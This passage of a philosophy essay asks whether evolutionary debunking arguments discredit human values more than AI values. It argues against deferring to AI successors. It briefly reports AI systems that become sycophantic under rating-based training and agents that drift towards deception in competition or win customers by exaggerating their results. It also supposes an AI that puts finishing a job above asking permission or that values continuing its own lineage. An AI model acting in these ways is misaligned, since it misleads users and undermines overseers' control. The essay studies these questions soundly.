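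Breeders who could recognise what is right might select for it. But then human moral judgement would be justified too, and the successionist would have to give up the claim that evolution discredited it. The analogy with breeding therefore weakens the comparison with natural selection, but it doesn't give AI values any advantage over human ones.

Boudry and Friederich think it quite plausible that very intelligent AIs will direct their own evolution, and they say that such selection wouldn't be blind. But the AIs would have to start from some standard, as any reasoner must, and they would have got it from people, from training or from earlier competition.

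### Three sources of an AI's values

An AI system's dispositions come from more than one place, and each source calls for a different debunking argument.

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of human writing. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Heylighen (2026) says that it absorbs human values along with human knowledge. If a model treats cruelty as bad because the people who wrote its training text did, then selection among AI agents didn't produce that attitude. Whatever debunks the writers' attitude debunks the model's equally, because the model copied it from them.

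Developers then train the model towards a target. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Heylighen compares this with natural selection, since successful responses become more frequent and unsuccessful ones disappear. But in training, a developer chooses what counts as success. If she rewards honesty because she has good reasons to think it matters, the model is honest partly because of those reasons, much as a child may be honest partly because of a parent's reasons. To debunk the model's disposition to be honest, one has to show that her judgement was bad or that the training missed its target. Training does sometimes miss, because many people give high ratings to answers that please them. Heylighen describes today's systems as sycophantic, though presumably no developer concluded that flattery was right.

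Competition among deployed agents is the only source of AI values that directly fits the parity argument. If a disposition is common because agents that had it won more customers or made more copies of themselves, its history is like the one debunkers attribute to human values.

It can be hard to separate training from competition, because developers often train for what will sell. One test is to ask whether the developer would have kept a disposition if it had driven customers away. If so, her judgement explains why the model has it; otherwise the market does, even though she carried out the training. Nobody knows how much of the outlook of current systems comes from each source. The parity argument is therefore stronger for a possible future in which AI agents have competed for many generations than for the assistants people use now.

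### Experiments with populations of agents

Researchers have begun to run such competitions on a small scale. The cleanest design is in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). It used populations of twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded version of one of the five most profitable agents' prompts.

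In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, that they produced. The average agent began by losing a little over 200 units a round in either market. Over the 25 rounds, though, selection was harsher in the market that charged for tokens, where about two agents went bankrupt per round on average, against 0.74 in the market with fines. The two markets produced very different agents:

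| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The experimenters ran each condition ten times. The random condition isolates the effect of rewording the prompts. Its changes weren't statistically significant, although they may reflect a slight tendency of the model to write more elaborate instructions. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed even though nobody penalised it. Agents that write less also reason less, so selection for short answers also produced wrong answers. In eight of the ten runs of that market, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

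Selection changed the population although the agents couldn't have been scheming or even trying to survive. They never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory between rounds.

In the market with fines, true answers spread because the experimenters knew the right answer to every problem and fined agents for missing it. In the other market, nothing connected an agent's survival with the truth, and true answers lost out to false ones. The experiment tested arithmetic skill rather than values, and it ran for only 25 rounds. But a competition that selected for correct moral beliefs would need something like the experimenters' answer key, and debunkers say that nobody has one.

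Other experiments come closer to values. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three language models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models wrote strategies for games in which individual and group interests conflict, and users tended to copy the choices of users who had earned more. In one game, contributions to a common fund were doubled and shared among the whole group. Contributing one unit returned half a unit to the contributor in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Across the games, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and collectively poor.

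*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar effect of population size. Groups of agents had to contribute enough to reach a shared target. When the whole population was a single group, selection favoured the model that contributed least, Qwen3-235B, and groups then missed the target more often than if the models had been picked at random. With seven or eight agents in the population and a moderate or high risk of disaster, selection favoured a different model. The favoured model also changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidates.

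Selection doesn't always favour selfishness. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier simulations, with agents built on ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which cooperative strategies won under most conditions. Pilgrim and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which cooperation increased over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among agents built on GPT-4o. The experiment had no random condition, so some of the change may have come from how new agents wrote their strategies.

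The cooperative results don't rebut the debunking argument, though a successionist might find them encouraging. In Joyce's account, selection also favored cooperation in humans because it was advantageous. And if the disposition that selection favors depends on whether a population has four members or eight, the fact that selection favored it is poor evidence that it is right, since population size has no obvious bearing on what is right.

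*Evolving Deception* (2026) studied agents that competed for contracts and could revise their own strategies, with no selection between agents. Across 50 scenarios and six kinds of agent, they drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could still succeed, and they increasingly found justifications for it. Competition can therefore distort an agent's values while the agent reflects on them, even when no agents are eliminated.

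### How AI could change which human preferences spread

Selection is still shaping human values, and AI may become part of that process. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. In their illustrative numbers, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to do the same. Nobody can see which type another person is.

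Everyone can see which AI the other person uses. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves the choice to its user. Without any AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population, because otherwise they have too little reason to trust a stranger. With moral AI, some cooperation is possible whenever they make up more than a sixth, because using a moral AI commits a person to cooperating.

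Suppose that 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators and the rest are selfish. Without AI, everyone would defect and earn 1, so neither type would become more common. With AI, the model implies that 70 per cent of the conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. These adopters can cooperate with each other, but selfish people can exploit them. On average, selfish people earn 2.12 and conditional cooperators earn about 1.31. Types that earn more become more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls towards a sixth, and the demand for moral AI falls towards zero.

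In this model, the satisfaction people get from cooperating affects what they do, but only material payoffs help their type spread. Ao and Wu thus treat human preferences as the copying example treats the dispositions of AI agents, and whether a preference is good makes no difference to whether it survives. They assume this rule without offering evidence that human preferences change in this way, so the model can't prove the debunker's premise. It does show that a preference's survival need have little to do with its merit. Letting people refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI makes neither preference better, but it changes which one survives, because there is then a stable outcome in which everybody adopts the moral AI, both types earn 3, and selection against the cooperators stops.

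### Does AI have any values to debunk?

Heylighen raises a more basic challenge to the premise about AI, arguing that current systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and natural selection has given it internal reactions that stand in for the test of survival. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. In Heylighen's view, the difference between good and bad begins with such reactions. An AI system does nothing to maintain itself. Data centre staff keep the power on, users supply the goals, and people select the system for its usefulness to them, not its ability to survive.

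Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and he allows that AI systems have values in that sense. If they had none, the parity argument would have nothing to apply to, and the successionist would have no AI values for humans to defer to. Heylighen thinks AI systems lack a drive of their own behind their preferences, but selection doesn't require one. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets had no drive to avoid bankruptcy and didn't know it was possible, but the thriftier ones still took over.

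Some researchers believe they have seen such a drive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents collected energy in a simple simulated world and reproduced without being told to. The paper suggests that they have "intrinsic reproductive drives". If so, Heylighen is wrong, but a simpler explanation is that the models learned this behaviour from human writing, which often describes creatures breeding when they have enough to eat. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), which also reports unprompted behaviour, describes training data as a "genetic memory" of what humans have learned about strategy. On this explanation, the agents' urge to reproduce is an acquired preference, and its evolutionary history is that of the humans and other animals described in the training data.

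## What does partners-in-guilt reasoning prove when both partners may be guilty?

Partners-in-guilt reasoning means answering a charge by pointing out that it applies equally to something else, as the parity argument does. Philosophers more often say "companions in guilt", a phrase they took from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie defended the moral error theory, on which people who make moral judgements are trying to state facts, but there are no moral facts. Cowie and Rowland, in their *Introduction* to a collection on such arguments, quote his advice to opponents to "look for companions in guilt".

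They illustrate the idea with a deliberately simple case. Suppose someone says there are no moral facts because people disagree so much about morality. People also disagree about the age of the earth. Scientists' best estimate is about 4.5 billion years, some creationists say about 6,000, and neither side looks likely to give way. But the earth obviously has an age. So disagreement alone can't show that a subject has no facts, and this argument against moral facts fails.

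The reasoning works only if the charge applies to the partner and it would be very implausible to find the partner guilty. Hallvard Lillehammer's encyclopedia entry *Companions in Guilt Strategy* builds the second condition into the definition by requiring the partner's credentials to be less controversial than those of the thing one is defending. When the reasoning works, it shows that there must be a mistake somewhere in the charge, but it doesn't locate the mistake or explain how anyone comes to know moral facts.

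Lillehammer distinguishes arguments by entailment, in which accepting the partner commits you to accepting the disputed thing, from arguments by analogy. The parity argument is the second kind, because it depends on a likeness between two histories. Any two things are alike in some respect, so the histories must share the feature the charge rests on, which is selection without regard to moral truth, and no other difference between them may offset that likeness.

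### Cuneo's partner and its critics

The best-known argument of this kind since Mackie compares moral facts with epistemic facts, which are facts about what people know or have good reason to believe. It is a fact of this sort that nobody should believe in astrology on the evidence we have. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Normative Web*, James Lenman's review of the 2007 book by the philosopher Terence Cuneo, sets out the core of the argument:

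1. There can be epistemic facts only if there are moral facts.
2. There are some epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts as well.

To support premise 1, Cuneo lists the features that make critics suspicious of moral facts. Moral facts bind us whatever we want, and recognising them is supposed to move us to act. They depend on ordinary facts but don't fit neatly into a scientific picture of the world. They also seem to explain very little, and people persistently disagree about them. Cuneo finds all these features in epistemic facts too. Lenman adapts one of Cuneo's examples, about a man who always aims to believe the worst of an acquaintance. If he sees her rescue children from a fire, he is justified in believing that she is brave, even though the belief frustrates his aim.

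Cuneo supports premise 2 by arguing that if there were no epistemic facts, nobody would have a reason to believe anything, including that there are no epistemic facts. Denying epistemic facts therefore seems self-defeating.

Some philosophers reply that the partners aren't alike. David Papineau compares judgements about what we ought to believe with judgements about chess, where moving your queen may be best even though nothing obliges you to play. In *Moral and epistemic open-question arguments* (2009), Chris Heathwood argues that epistemic facts could simply be descriptive facts about the world, whereas moral facts could not. Christopher Cowie later wrote a book defending the comparison with games. In their review of it, *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, Cuneo and Case imagine people so coddled by technology that bad reasoning never stops them getting what they want. Cuneo and Case think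 these people would still have reason to avoid ignorance and superstition, which wouldn't be true if reasoning well mattered only because it was useful. They admit that Cowie may not share this intuition.

Other philosophers accept the comparison and conclude that both partners are guilty. Bart Streumer holds that there are no reasons to believe anything, and that this doesn't make the error theory false. Jonas Olson agrees that there are no irreducible reasons for belief, but he thinks that evidence can serve most of the same purposes. Cowie and Rowland point out that this response is always available. If moral scepticism implies mathematical scepticism, most people will infer that moral scepticism is false, because they are sure of their mathematics. But a sufficiently determined moral sceptic can infer instead that we have no mathematical knowledge either.

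Cowie had argued earlier, in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* (2014), that the comparison with epistemic facts couldn't succeed at all. Cowie asks why we should believe that the partner is innocent. If the reason is that denying epistemic facts is self-defeating, the defence rests on a feature that moral facts lack, since someone can have excellent reasons for believing that nothing is right or wrong. If instead the reason is that some beliefs plainly are better justified than others, a defender of morality can say in the same way that torturing babies for fun plainly is wrong. But if this is a good reply to the error theory, she could have made it at the start, and the partner is redundant. Louise Hanson thinks the dilemma fails once we separate the metaphysical use of such arguments from their use in persuading an opponent, but it is still a useful test for the AI case.

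### When nobody knows that the partner is innocent

Suppose a plagiarism detection program flags Ann's essay, and Ann shows her teacher that it also flags Ben's. If Ben wrote his essay in a supervised exam with no access to sources, the program must be unreliable and Ann is cleared of this charge. But if nobody knows how Ben wrote his essay, both may have copied. Ann has still shown that the teacher can't take a prize away from her because of the program and then give it to Ben.

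Human values are in Ann's position, and selected AI values are in Ben's when nobody knows how he wrote his essay. If values spread among AI agents because they helped the agents win customers, we have no independent assurance that those values are justified, because a successionist who debunks human morality can't call on human judges to vouch for them.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the partner. Suppose that in 600 of 1,000 equally likely cases it is true that selection discredits the values it produces. Take a partner whose innocence we are 99 per cent sure of, and suppose that before we notice the connection, its innocence seems to have nothing to do with whether the charge is sound. Then the partner is innocent in 594 of the 600 cases in which the charge is sound. When we discover that the charge, if sound, would convict the partner, we have to rule those 594 cases out.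 The charge is then sound in only 6 of the remaining 406 cases, and our confidence in it falls from 60 per cent to about 1.5. If we had been only 10 per cent sure that the partner was innocent, we would rule out 60 cases and keep 540 out of 940, so our confidence would fall only to about 57 per cent. In general, if *p* is our initial confidence in the charge and *q* is our independent confidence in the partner's innocence, our confidence afterwards should be

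p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

When *q* is zero, this equals *p*, and the partner makes no difference. With selected AI values, it is hard to see what could justify a *q* much above zero until the charge against human judgement is answered.

The parity argument therefore can't show that human values are justified. But if the debunking argument applies equally to human and AI values, it either discredits both or fails against both, and neither result favours deferring to the AIs. This conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's values being justified, so Cowie's dilemma doesn't arise. It does arise for someone who tries to vindicate human morality by comparing it with AI values. She would need a reason to think that selected AI values are justified. If the reason applied only to AIs, it wouldn't support human values, and if it also applied to humans, the comparison would be unnecessary.

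### Kahane's complaint about selective debunking

The successionist may reply that the charge doesn't apply to the values that count in favour of AI. Human debunkers have made similar claims for their own favourite values, and Kahane argues that these claims are not easy to defend. He proposes, as a rule of fairness, that anyone who attacks an opponent's belief by pointing to an influence unrelated to truth should first make sure that the same or a similar influence didn't shape their own belief.

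Kahane follows one line of debunking to show how hard this rule is to satisfy. Joshua Greene asks whether people can be comfortable with ignoring desperate strangers far away if they do so only because evolution left them unmoved by distant suffering. Greene hopes the question will lead people to help strangers. Kahane notes that people could also become consistent by helping nobody, and that evolution also explains why they care about helping anyone at all. An egoist can therefore use Greene's reasoning to ask whether he should sacrifice his own welfare merely because an accident of evolution made him sensitive to the needs of others.

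Evolutionary debunking also undermines egoism. Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter point out that evolution explains why animals care more about their own pain and death than about anyone else's. The belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad, whoever feels them, is not a safe alternative, because Kahane regards it as one of the most obvious candidates for debunking. He asks whether utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, is "merely half-hearted scepticism".

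Local debunking is hard to keep from becoming global because both kinds of debunker share the premise that evolution doesn't track moral truth. Someone who denies that premise to protect her own values can no longer use it against other people's. She can instead say that evolution explains only some moral beliefs, which Kahane finds plausible given how much moral beliefs vary between cultures. But he expects evolution to explain very many of them, including some of the most fundamental.

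Kahane was writing about disputes among human moral philosophers, but his rule applies just as well to a successionist who dismisses human morality as evolved and then says that AI successors would be better because they would be more intelligent, more complex or happier. Whether a machine is more intelligent than people is a factual question that tests might settle. The claim that the world would be better if more intelligent beings replaced less intelligent ones is a value judgement, and at present humans are the ones making it.

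The judgement about happiness relies on the belief that pleasure is good, so it doesn't survive a serious attempt at debunking. On intelligence, Kahane mentions the philosopher Roger Crisp's suggestion that we value accomplishment apart from any pleasure it brings only because early societies that valued it did better than those that didn't. We could easily explain our admiration for clever people the same way, since they must have been useful to have around. Our taste for complexity has no equally obvious explanation, but if it is an accidental by-product of some other trait, we have no more reason to trust it. These explanations are speculative, though hardly more so than the ones the successionist uses against human morality.

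A successionist might answer that reasoning has taken these values well beyond their evolutionary origins. Dan Faggella wants consciousness to spread much further than humans could take it, which natural selection hardly taught our ancestors to want. An example from Kahane applies here, although he aims it at utilitarians who claim that impartial benevolence is exempt from debunking. A man spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that nothing is special about his backyard, and that if he should count any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. The critic is right about consistency, but if counting grass is pointless, so is counting all of it. Similarly, if natural selection discredited our belief that consciousness is precious, extending that belief to the rest of the universe doesn't make it credible again.

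Kahane speculates that if we gave up every value that evolution explains, what remained, if anything, might be a lofty kind of perfectionism, an ideal of excellence that gives little weight to pleasure, pain or health. A successionist who wants superintelligence for its own sake could say that she holds this ideal. She would still have to show that she hasn't overlooked an evolutionary explanation for it, and Crisp's suggestion about accomplishment is a reason to suspect that she has.

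Debunking only takes reasons away, so showing that someone isn't justified in believing that humanity should continue doesn't justify anyone in believing that it should end.

### Can the successionist argue only from her opponent's premises?

The successionist's best reply is that she doesn't need to believe in any of these values, because she can argue from what her opponent believes. "You think happiness is good and intelligence is worth having," she may say, "and the machines will have more of both. By your own standards, you should step aside." If those standards are worthless, that is a problem for her opponent.

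It is legitimate to show that a view contradicts itself without accepting any of its premises. The defender of human values argues this way when she borrows the successionist's premise that selection discredits values, so she can't object to the method.

But the opponent has other beliefs too. She probably thinks that killing people is wrong, that children's lives matter, and that a happy population doesn't acquire the right to replace a less happy one. The successionist has to explain why she should keep her beliefs about happiness and intelligence but give up these others. If the explanation is that evolution produced them, it also applies to her beliefs about happiness and intelligence. If the explanation is an ordinary moral argument, for example that only well-being matters in the end, the case no longer relies on evolution. The opponent can then assess that argument on its merits, using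 the moral judgement that the successionist wanted to disqualify.

Even if the successionist finds a contradiction in her opponent's beliefs, that doesn't show which belief the opponent should give up. The opponent may decide that happiness shouldn't be maximised regardless of who has it, especially if she was much less sure of that belief than of her objection to extinction.

The reply also works only in a debate. A successionist who builds a successor, or votes to let others build one, needs a reason of her own, and premises she accepts only for the sake of argument can't give her one. The defender of human values doesn't have this problem, because she only wanted to show that an argument for deference fails.

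Kahane points out a further limit: evolutionary debunking has force only against people who believe in stance-independent moral truth, because otherwise there is no such truth for our evolved beliefs to be wrong about. An opponent who thinks that value depends on what people care about can accept the whole evolutionary account without changing her mind about extinction. Since the successionist is arguing only from premises this opponent accepts, he can't use the debunking argument against her.

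### Does the charge reach mathematics?

Selected AI values can't serve as the innocent partner, but mathematics might. Like moral facts, mathematical facts have no obvious causal contact with the human brain. If evolutionary debunking discredits mathematical beliefs as much as moral ones, most people will conclude that debunking is faulty. It would then fail against human values and, for the same reason, against selected AI values.

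Debunkers usually say that mathematics is different because mathematical beliefs were useful to our ancestors only when they were true, as in Joyce's example of the three wolves that enter a cave and the two that come out. Cowie's survey *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* describes this contrast in terms of sensitivity, where a belief is sensitive if we would not have held it had the facts been different. Mathematical beliefs seem to be sensitive, but moral beliefs seem not to be, since we would think it good to care for our children whether or not it was.

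The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane rejects the contrast. Most realists think that basic moral truths are necessary, so cruelty for fun could not have been all right. If so, there is no possible situation in which the moral truth is different and our beliefs are the same, and moral beliefs are sensitive after all. This argument looks suspect, since we seem able at least to conceive of morality being different. But we can also conceive of mathematics being different, and Clarke-Doane argues that almost all of our mathematical beliefs would have stayed the same if it were.

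To survive, our ancestors had to be right about wolves, but not about whether numbers also exist, as mathematical realists believe they do. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, thinks that such examples seem to show otherwise partly because people confuse arithmetic with elementary logic. An ancestor who got the sum wrong would have been eaten, but all he needed to know was that this wolf, that wolf and the other one went in, that two of them came out, and that there was therefore still a wolf inside. A logician can write this using "and", "not", "some" and "is the same as", without mentioning numbers.

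A debunker can also contrast mathematics with morality by citing Gilbert Harman's observation that scientists use mathematical principles to explain what they observe, but never seem to need moral principles for this. However, Clarke-Doane's *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* distinguishes justifying our beliefs about a subject from explaining how we came to be reliable about it. The success of physics may help justify our mathematical beliefs, but it doesn't explain how evolved brains came to be good at set theory.

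Clarke-Doane thinks morality and mathematics differ in some respects. He suggests that mathematical systems with incompatible axioms may all be true, each of its own subject matter, with nothing more to settle. If human morality and some AI morality were both true in this way, we would still have to decide what to do when they conflicted. Ramon Das replies that mathematicians face a parallel question about what to believe.

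The comparison with mathematics is a stronger defence than the comparison with AI values, because hardly anyone is willing to give up mathematics. But it isn't decisive, because, as Cowie notes in a survey, a debunker can restate the challenge without relying on sensitivity. Koon, for example, asks what a faculty evolved to do and whether anything independent can check it. Builders check a good deal of arithmetic whenever a bridge carries the load they calculated. It is less clear that anything comparable checks the axioms of set theory, and harder still to find a check on the belief that cruelty is wrong. So the debunker may be able to challenge ethics without challenging arithmetic, but the same challenge would apply to part of higher mathematics.

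### Does it reach the norms the debunker uses?

A debunker tells us to stop trusting beliefs whose source is indifferent to truth. This instruction is itself a norm about what to believe, and it isn't hard to imagine how selection might have favoured it. Ancestors who went on trusting a companion who guessed where the water was would have gone thirsty more often than those who stopped listening to him. If selection shaped our norms of reasoning without regard to whether they are the right ones, the debunking argument applies to them:

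1. Selection shaped our norms of reasoning without regard to whether they are correct.
2. We should not trust what selection shaped in this way.
3. So we should not trust our norms of reasoning, and premise 2 is one of them.

Anyone who accepts the conclusion loses her reason for accepting premise 2. Street has extended her dilemma to realism about reasons for belief. Evers (2015) argues in *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* that a realist about such reasons can resist both sides of the dilemma. Joyce denies that the debunking of morality extends to norms of belief.

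Debunkers have a possible way out, and it is the one Cuneo's critics took. Lenman suggests that when we call A a reason to believe B, we often mean only that A makes B more probable. In symbols,

P(B | A and e) > P(B | e),

where *e* is whatever background evidence we already have. Smoke makes fire more probable whatever anyone thinks about it, and it is easy to see how noticing this would help a creature survive. The debunker can then present her argument as a claim about probabilities. An intuition that selection would have given us in any case doesn't make a moral claim more probable, and this is so whether or not there are any norms of reasoning.

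Cowie's survey raises three difficulties for this approach. Its defenders must say how probable a claim must be before it is reasonable to believe it, which background evidence counts, and what kind of probability is involved. The natural answers mention what a person is permitted to believe, what she already justifiably believes, and how confident a reasonable person would be. If those answers are right, the approach still relies on norms. The debunker can also say that she is addressing only people who want true beliefs, and most people do. This seems to keep her argument from refuting itself, provided she gives up the claim that everyone ought to follow the evidence regardless of what they want.

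Some doubt about reasoning has nothing to do with natural selection, because nobody can show that human reasoning is reliable without using it. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) grants that evolution may have profoundly affected our normative judgements but argues that, for the most part, we can't conclude anything from this about the ultimate grounds of normativity. If the problem is that no reasoner can independently verify its own basic methods, it applies to an AI as much as to a person, even if the AI never competed with anything.

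A successionist has particular reason to keep the charge from extending this far. Her case against human morality depends on evolutionary biology being credible. She will probably also want to say that the machines will reason better than we do, which she can do only if our standards for telling good reasoning from bad are sound.

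## Would a defence that saves human values save AI values too?

Philosophers who believe in stance-independent moral truth have answered the debunkers in several ways. If one of these answers succeeds, selection doesn't discredit the values it produces, and the first premise of the parity argument is false. A successionist who is losing the argument about human values may welcome this, because she can say that the same answer defends AI values. Whether she is right depends on whether AIs satisfy that answer's assumptions.

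### Survival as a third factor

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) argues that the strongest version of the challenge is to explain why our moral beliefs match the independent truths as often as realists think they do. Beliefs can match facts because the facts cause them, as a fire causes the belief that there is a fire, or because the beliefs create the facts, as our agreement that a piece of paper is money makes it money. Realists like Enoch can use neither explanation, since they think that moral truths don't cause our beliefs or depend on them. But two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set both. A third-factor reply looks for something connected to both our moral beliefs and the moral truths that could explain their match in a similar way.

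Enoch's third factor is survival. Natural selection favoured ancestors who judged that they should do what helped them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, then what helped them survive was usually somewhat good too, so many of their judgements were true. This requires only that selection favoured something that is in fact good, not that selection favoured it because it was good. Enoch needs only a tendency towards truth, so he can admit that selection left us with plenty of mistakes.

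Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, quotes the premise in Enoch's own words. After survival and reproductive success he adds a bracket, "(or whatever else evolution 'aims' at)". Evolution doesn't literally aim at anything, but the bracket makes the premise very general, and a machine could borrow it almost unchanged. Call an AI agent, together with its copies and the later versions that developers derive from it, a lineage. Here are the two arguments side by side:

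| Step | Human version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selection favoured people who judged that what helped them survive was good. | Competition favoured agents that judged that what helped their lineage continue was good. |
| 2 | Human survival is at least somewhat good. | The continuation of AI lineages is at least somewhat good. |
| 3 | So what helps people survive is usually somewhat good. | So what helps AI lineages continue is usually somewhat good. |
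| 4 | So selection favoured judgements that are often true. | So competition favoured judgements that are often true. |

The form is the same, so anyone who accepts the human version and rejects the AI version has to object to one of its premises. Nearly everything depends on step 2. Take a hundred claims that something is good, fifty of them about things that help the believer survive, and suppose that half of the hundred are true. Selection makes 90 per cent of the survival claims seem right, whether or not they are true, and 10 per cent of the others. Fifty claims will then seem right altogether. If survival is good, perhaps forty of the true claims are about survival and ten are not. In that case

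0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37

of the fifty claims that seem right are true, which is 74 per cent. If survival has no bearing on what is good, the true claims divide evenly, and only 25 of the fifty are true, as they would be if we had picked claims at random. If survival tends to be bad, so that only ten of the true claims are about survival, the number drops to 13. Selection did exactly the same thing in all these cases. The sums also come out the same if we replace the believer's survival with the continuation of an agent's lineage.

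The philosopher Knut Skarsaune has defended realism with a conditional argument of this kind about pain, summarised in Kahane's *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). If pain is bad, selection led us to true beliefs about it. If pain isn't bad, our beliefs about it are badly mistaken, but they would be mistaken whatever their history. An AI could make the same argument about the value of continuing its lineage. Kahane points out that the argument doesn't yet defend the conviction that pain is bad, because that requires the further premise that pain is in fact bad. The AI would likewise have to add that its lineage is worth continuing.

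Humans have some reason to accept their own step 2 and doubt the AI's. Staying alive is normally good for a person, because she goes on to enjoy things and see her friends. A lineage of agents could continue for a thousand years without benefiting anyone, if none of the agents felt anything or cared about anything. But this reason is itself a moral belief about what makes survival worth having, and an AI might not share it. The continuation of its lineage might seem as obviously good to the AI as staying alive seems to us.

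Most people would accept one version of the AI argument. Agents spread when customers like their work, and satisfying people is at least somewhat good, so an agent that believes it should do its work well will tend to be right. But success stops matching goodness whenever an agent can win customers by merely appearing useful, for example by exaggerating how well its work went. The third factor in this version is also human satisfaction, so it can't vindicate an AI value that doesn't concern people.

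### The faculties behind rights

Erik Wielenberg proposes a different third factor, our cognitive faculties. *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, a critical article on the Christian website Moral Apologetics, quotes a passage saying that if there are any rights at all, "their presence is guaranteed by certain cognitive faculties". A creature also needs those faculties to believe that it has rights, so if rights exist, any creature that believes it has them is correct. Evolution gave our ancestors those faculties because they were useful, and true beliefs about rights came with them.

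The historian Richard Carrier, another critic, quotes the principle behind this. Under this principle, "any being that can reason, suffer, experience happiness", tell right from wrong, choose between them and set goals for itself has obligations and rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. The principle doesn't mention humans, so an AI that met all the conditions would have these rights, and a belief that it had them would be true.

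But a machine can have the belief without the faculties. People who claim rights can generally also suffer and be happy. A language model might claim rights because it learned to write from people, who often claim them, and yet be unable to suffer. The cause of its claim would then have nothing to do with what gives a being rights, so the third-factor explanation would fail for that model even if it succeeds for us. This difference would disappear if we had good evidence that the model could suffer.

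Moral Apologetics' *Making Sense of Morality* objects that some humans lack these faculties and the rest have them to different degrees, so it is unclear why everyone should have equal rights. A successionist might use this objection to argue that if better reasoning brought greater rights, a sufficiently intelligent machine could have far greater rights than any person. Wielenberg could reply that a being needs only enough of each faculty, and that having more brings no further rights. This doesn't help people who fall below the threshold, but it does prevent greater intelligence from conferring authority. An AI that used the principle to vindicate its belief in its own right to life would also have to admit that most humans meet the same conditions and have that right too. The principle would therefore be a poor basis for arguing that AI should replace humanity.

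### May the defenders assume what they are defending?

Enoch and Wielenberg both rely on a moral premise, which is the kind of belief the debunker tells them to doubt. Street calls reasoning of this kind "trivially question-begging". We can't show that selection led us to the truth about survival by assuming that survival is good, because we would also believe that if selection had misled us. Koon would say that they are reasoning like Alex, who trusted his eyes while drugged because they showed him geese.

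Vavova agrees that simply insisting that one's beliefs are true is suspicious. Someone who ignores any evidence against what he knows, on the grounds that it must be misleading, will never correct a mistake. But she thinks Street's complaint relies on too strict a rule, that you can't rationally keep a belief unless you have a good reason to think it true that doesn't depend on anything in doubt. Nobody can check all the senses at once without trusting some of them, so the rule would require us to give up every belief based on perception, and with it all of science, including the theory of evolution. Because the rule counts against all our beliefs, it doesn't show that morality has a special problem.

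Vavova thinks we may keep our beliefs until someone gives us good reason to think they are mistaken. She thinks a debunker can't supply such a reason without some idea of what is right. For example, distrusting people who looked different may once have been advantageous, but we can call that distrust a mistake only because we believe racial discrimination is wrong. If the debunker lets us use beliefs like that one, we can also use them to defend our values.

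Koon answers that we can suspend judgement without assuming anything. Suppose aliens had implanted our moral instincts to make us obedient. Obedience might conceivably be the highest good, in which case the aliens would have made us excellent judges of morality. We could distrust our instincts without ruling this out, as long as we treated it as one possibility among very many and had no special reason to believe it. This reply is good if we should start by dividing our confidence among all possible moralities, giving very little to each. A realist will deny that we should, because she thinks a morality on which pain is bad is more plausible from the outset than one on which pain doesn't matter.

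If Vavova is right, an AI can claim the same presumption of innocence. If it believes that finishing a job matters more than asking permission, it may keep that belief until someone gives it a good reason to think it mistaken, and the reason has to make sense to the AI given its other beliefs. Kahane says that such a permission could in principle be used to avoid any debunking of "a normative conviction that we find antecedently plausible". He is writing about utilitarians who want to keep their belief that pain is bad while debunking other people's favouritism towards their families, and he points out that the people who favour their families may use the permission too.

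But humans who assess an AI's values may start from what humans find plausible, which makes it fairly easy to debunk particular AI values. Vavova thinks that modest debunking arguments have the best prospects, because they leave us plenty of other beliefs to argue from. Her example is a study in which people preferred CVs with stereotypically white names to identical CVs with stereotypically black ones. Hardly anyone thinks that a name makes someone better at a job, so this pattern gives us good reason to distrust such preferences, even if we don't know how they evolved. Similarly, someone who thinks honesty matters and learns that competition has favoured agents that exaggerate has good reason to distrust those agents if they say that exaggeration is harmless.

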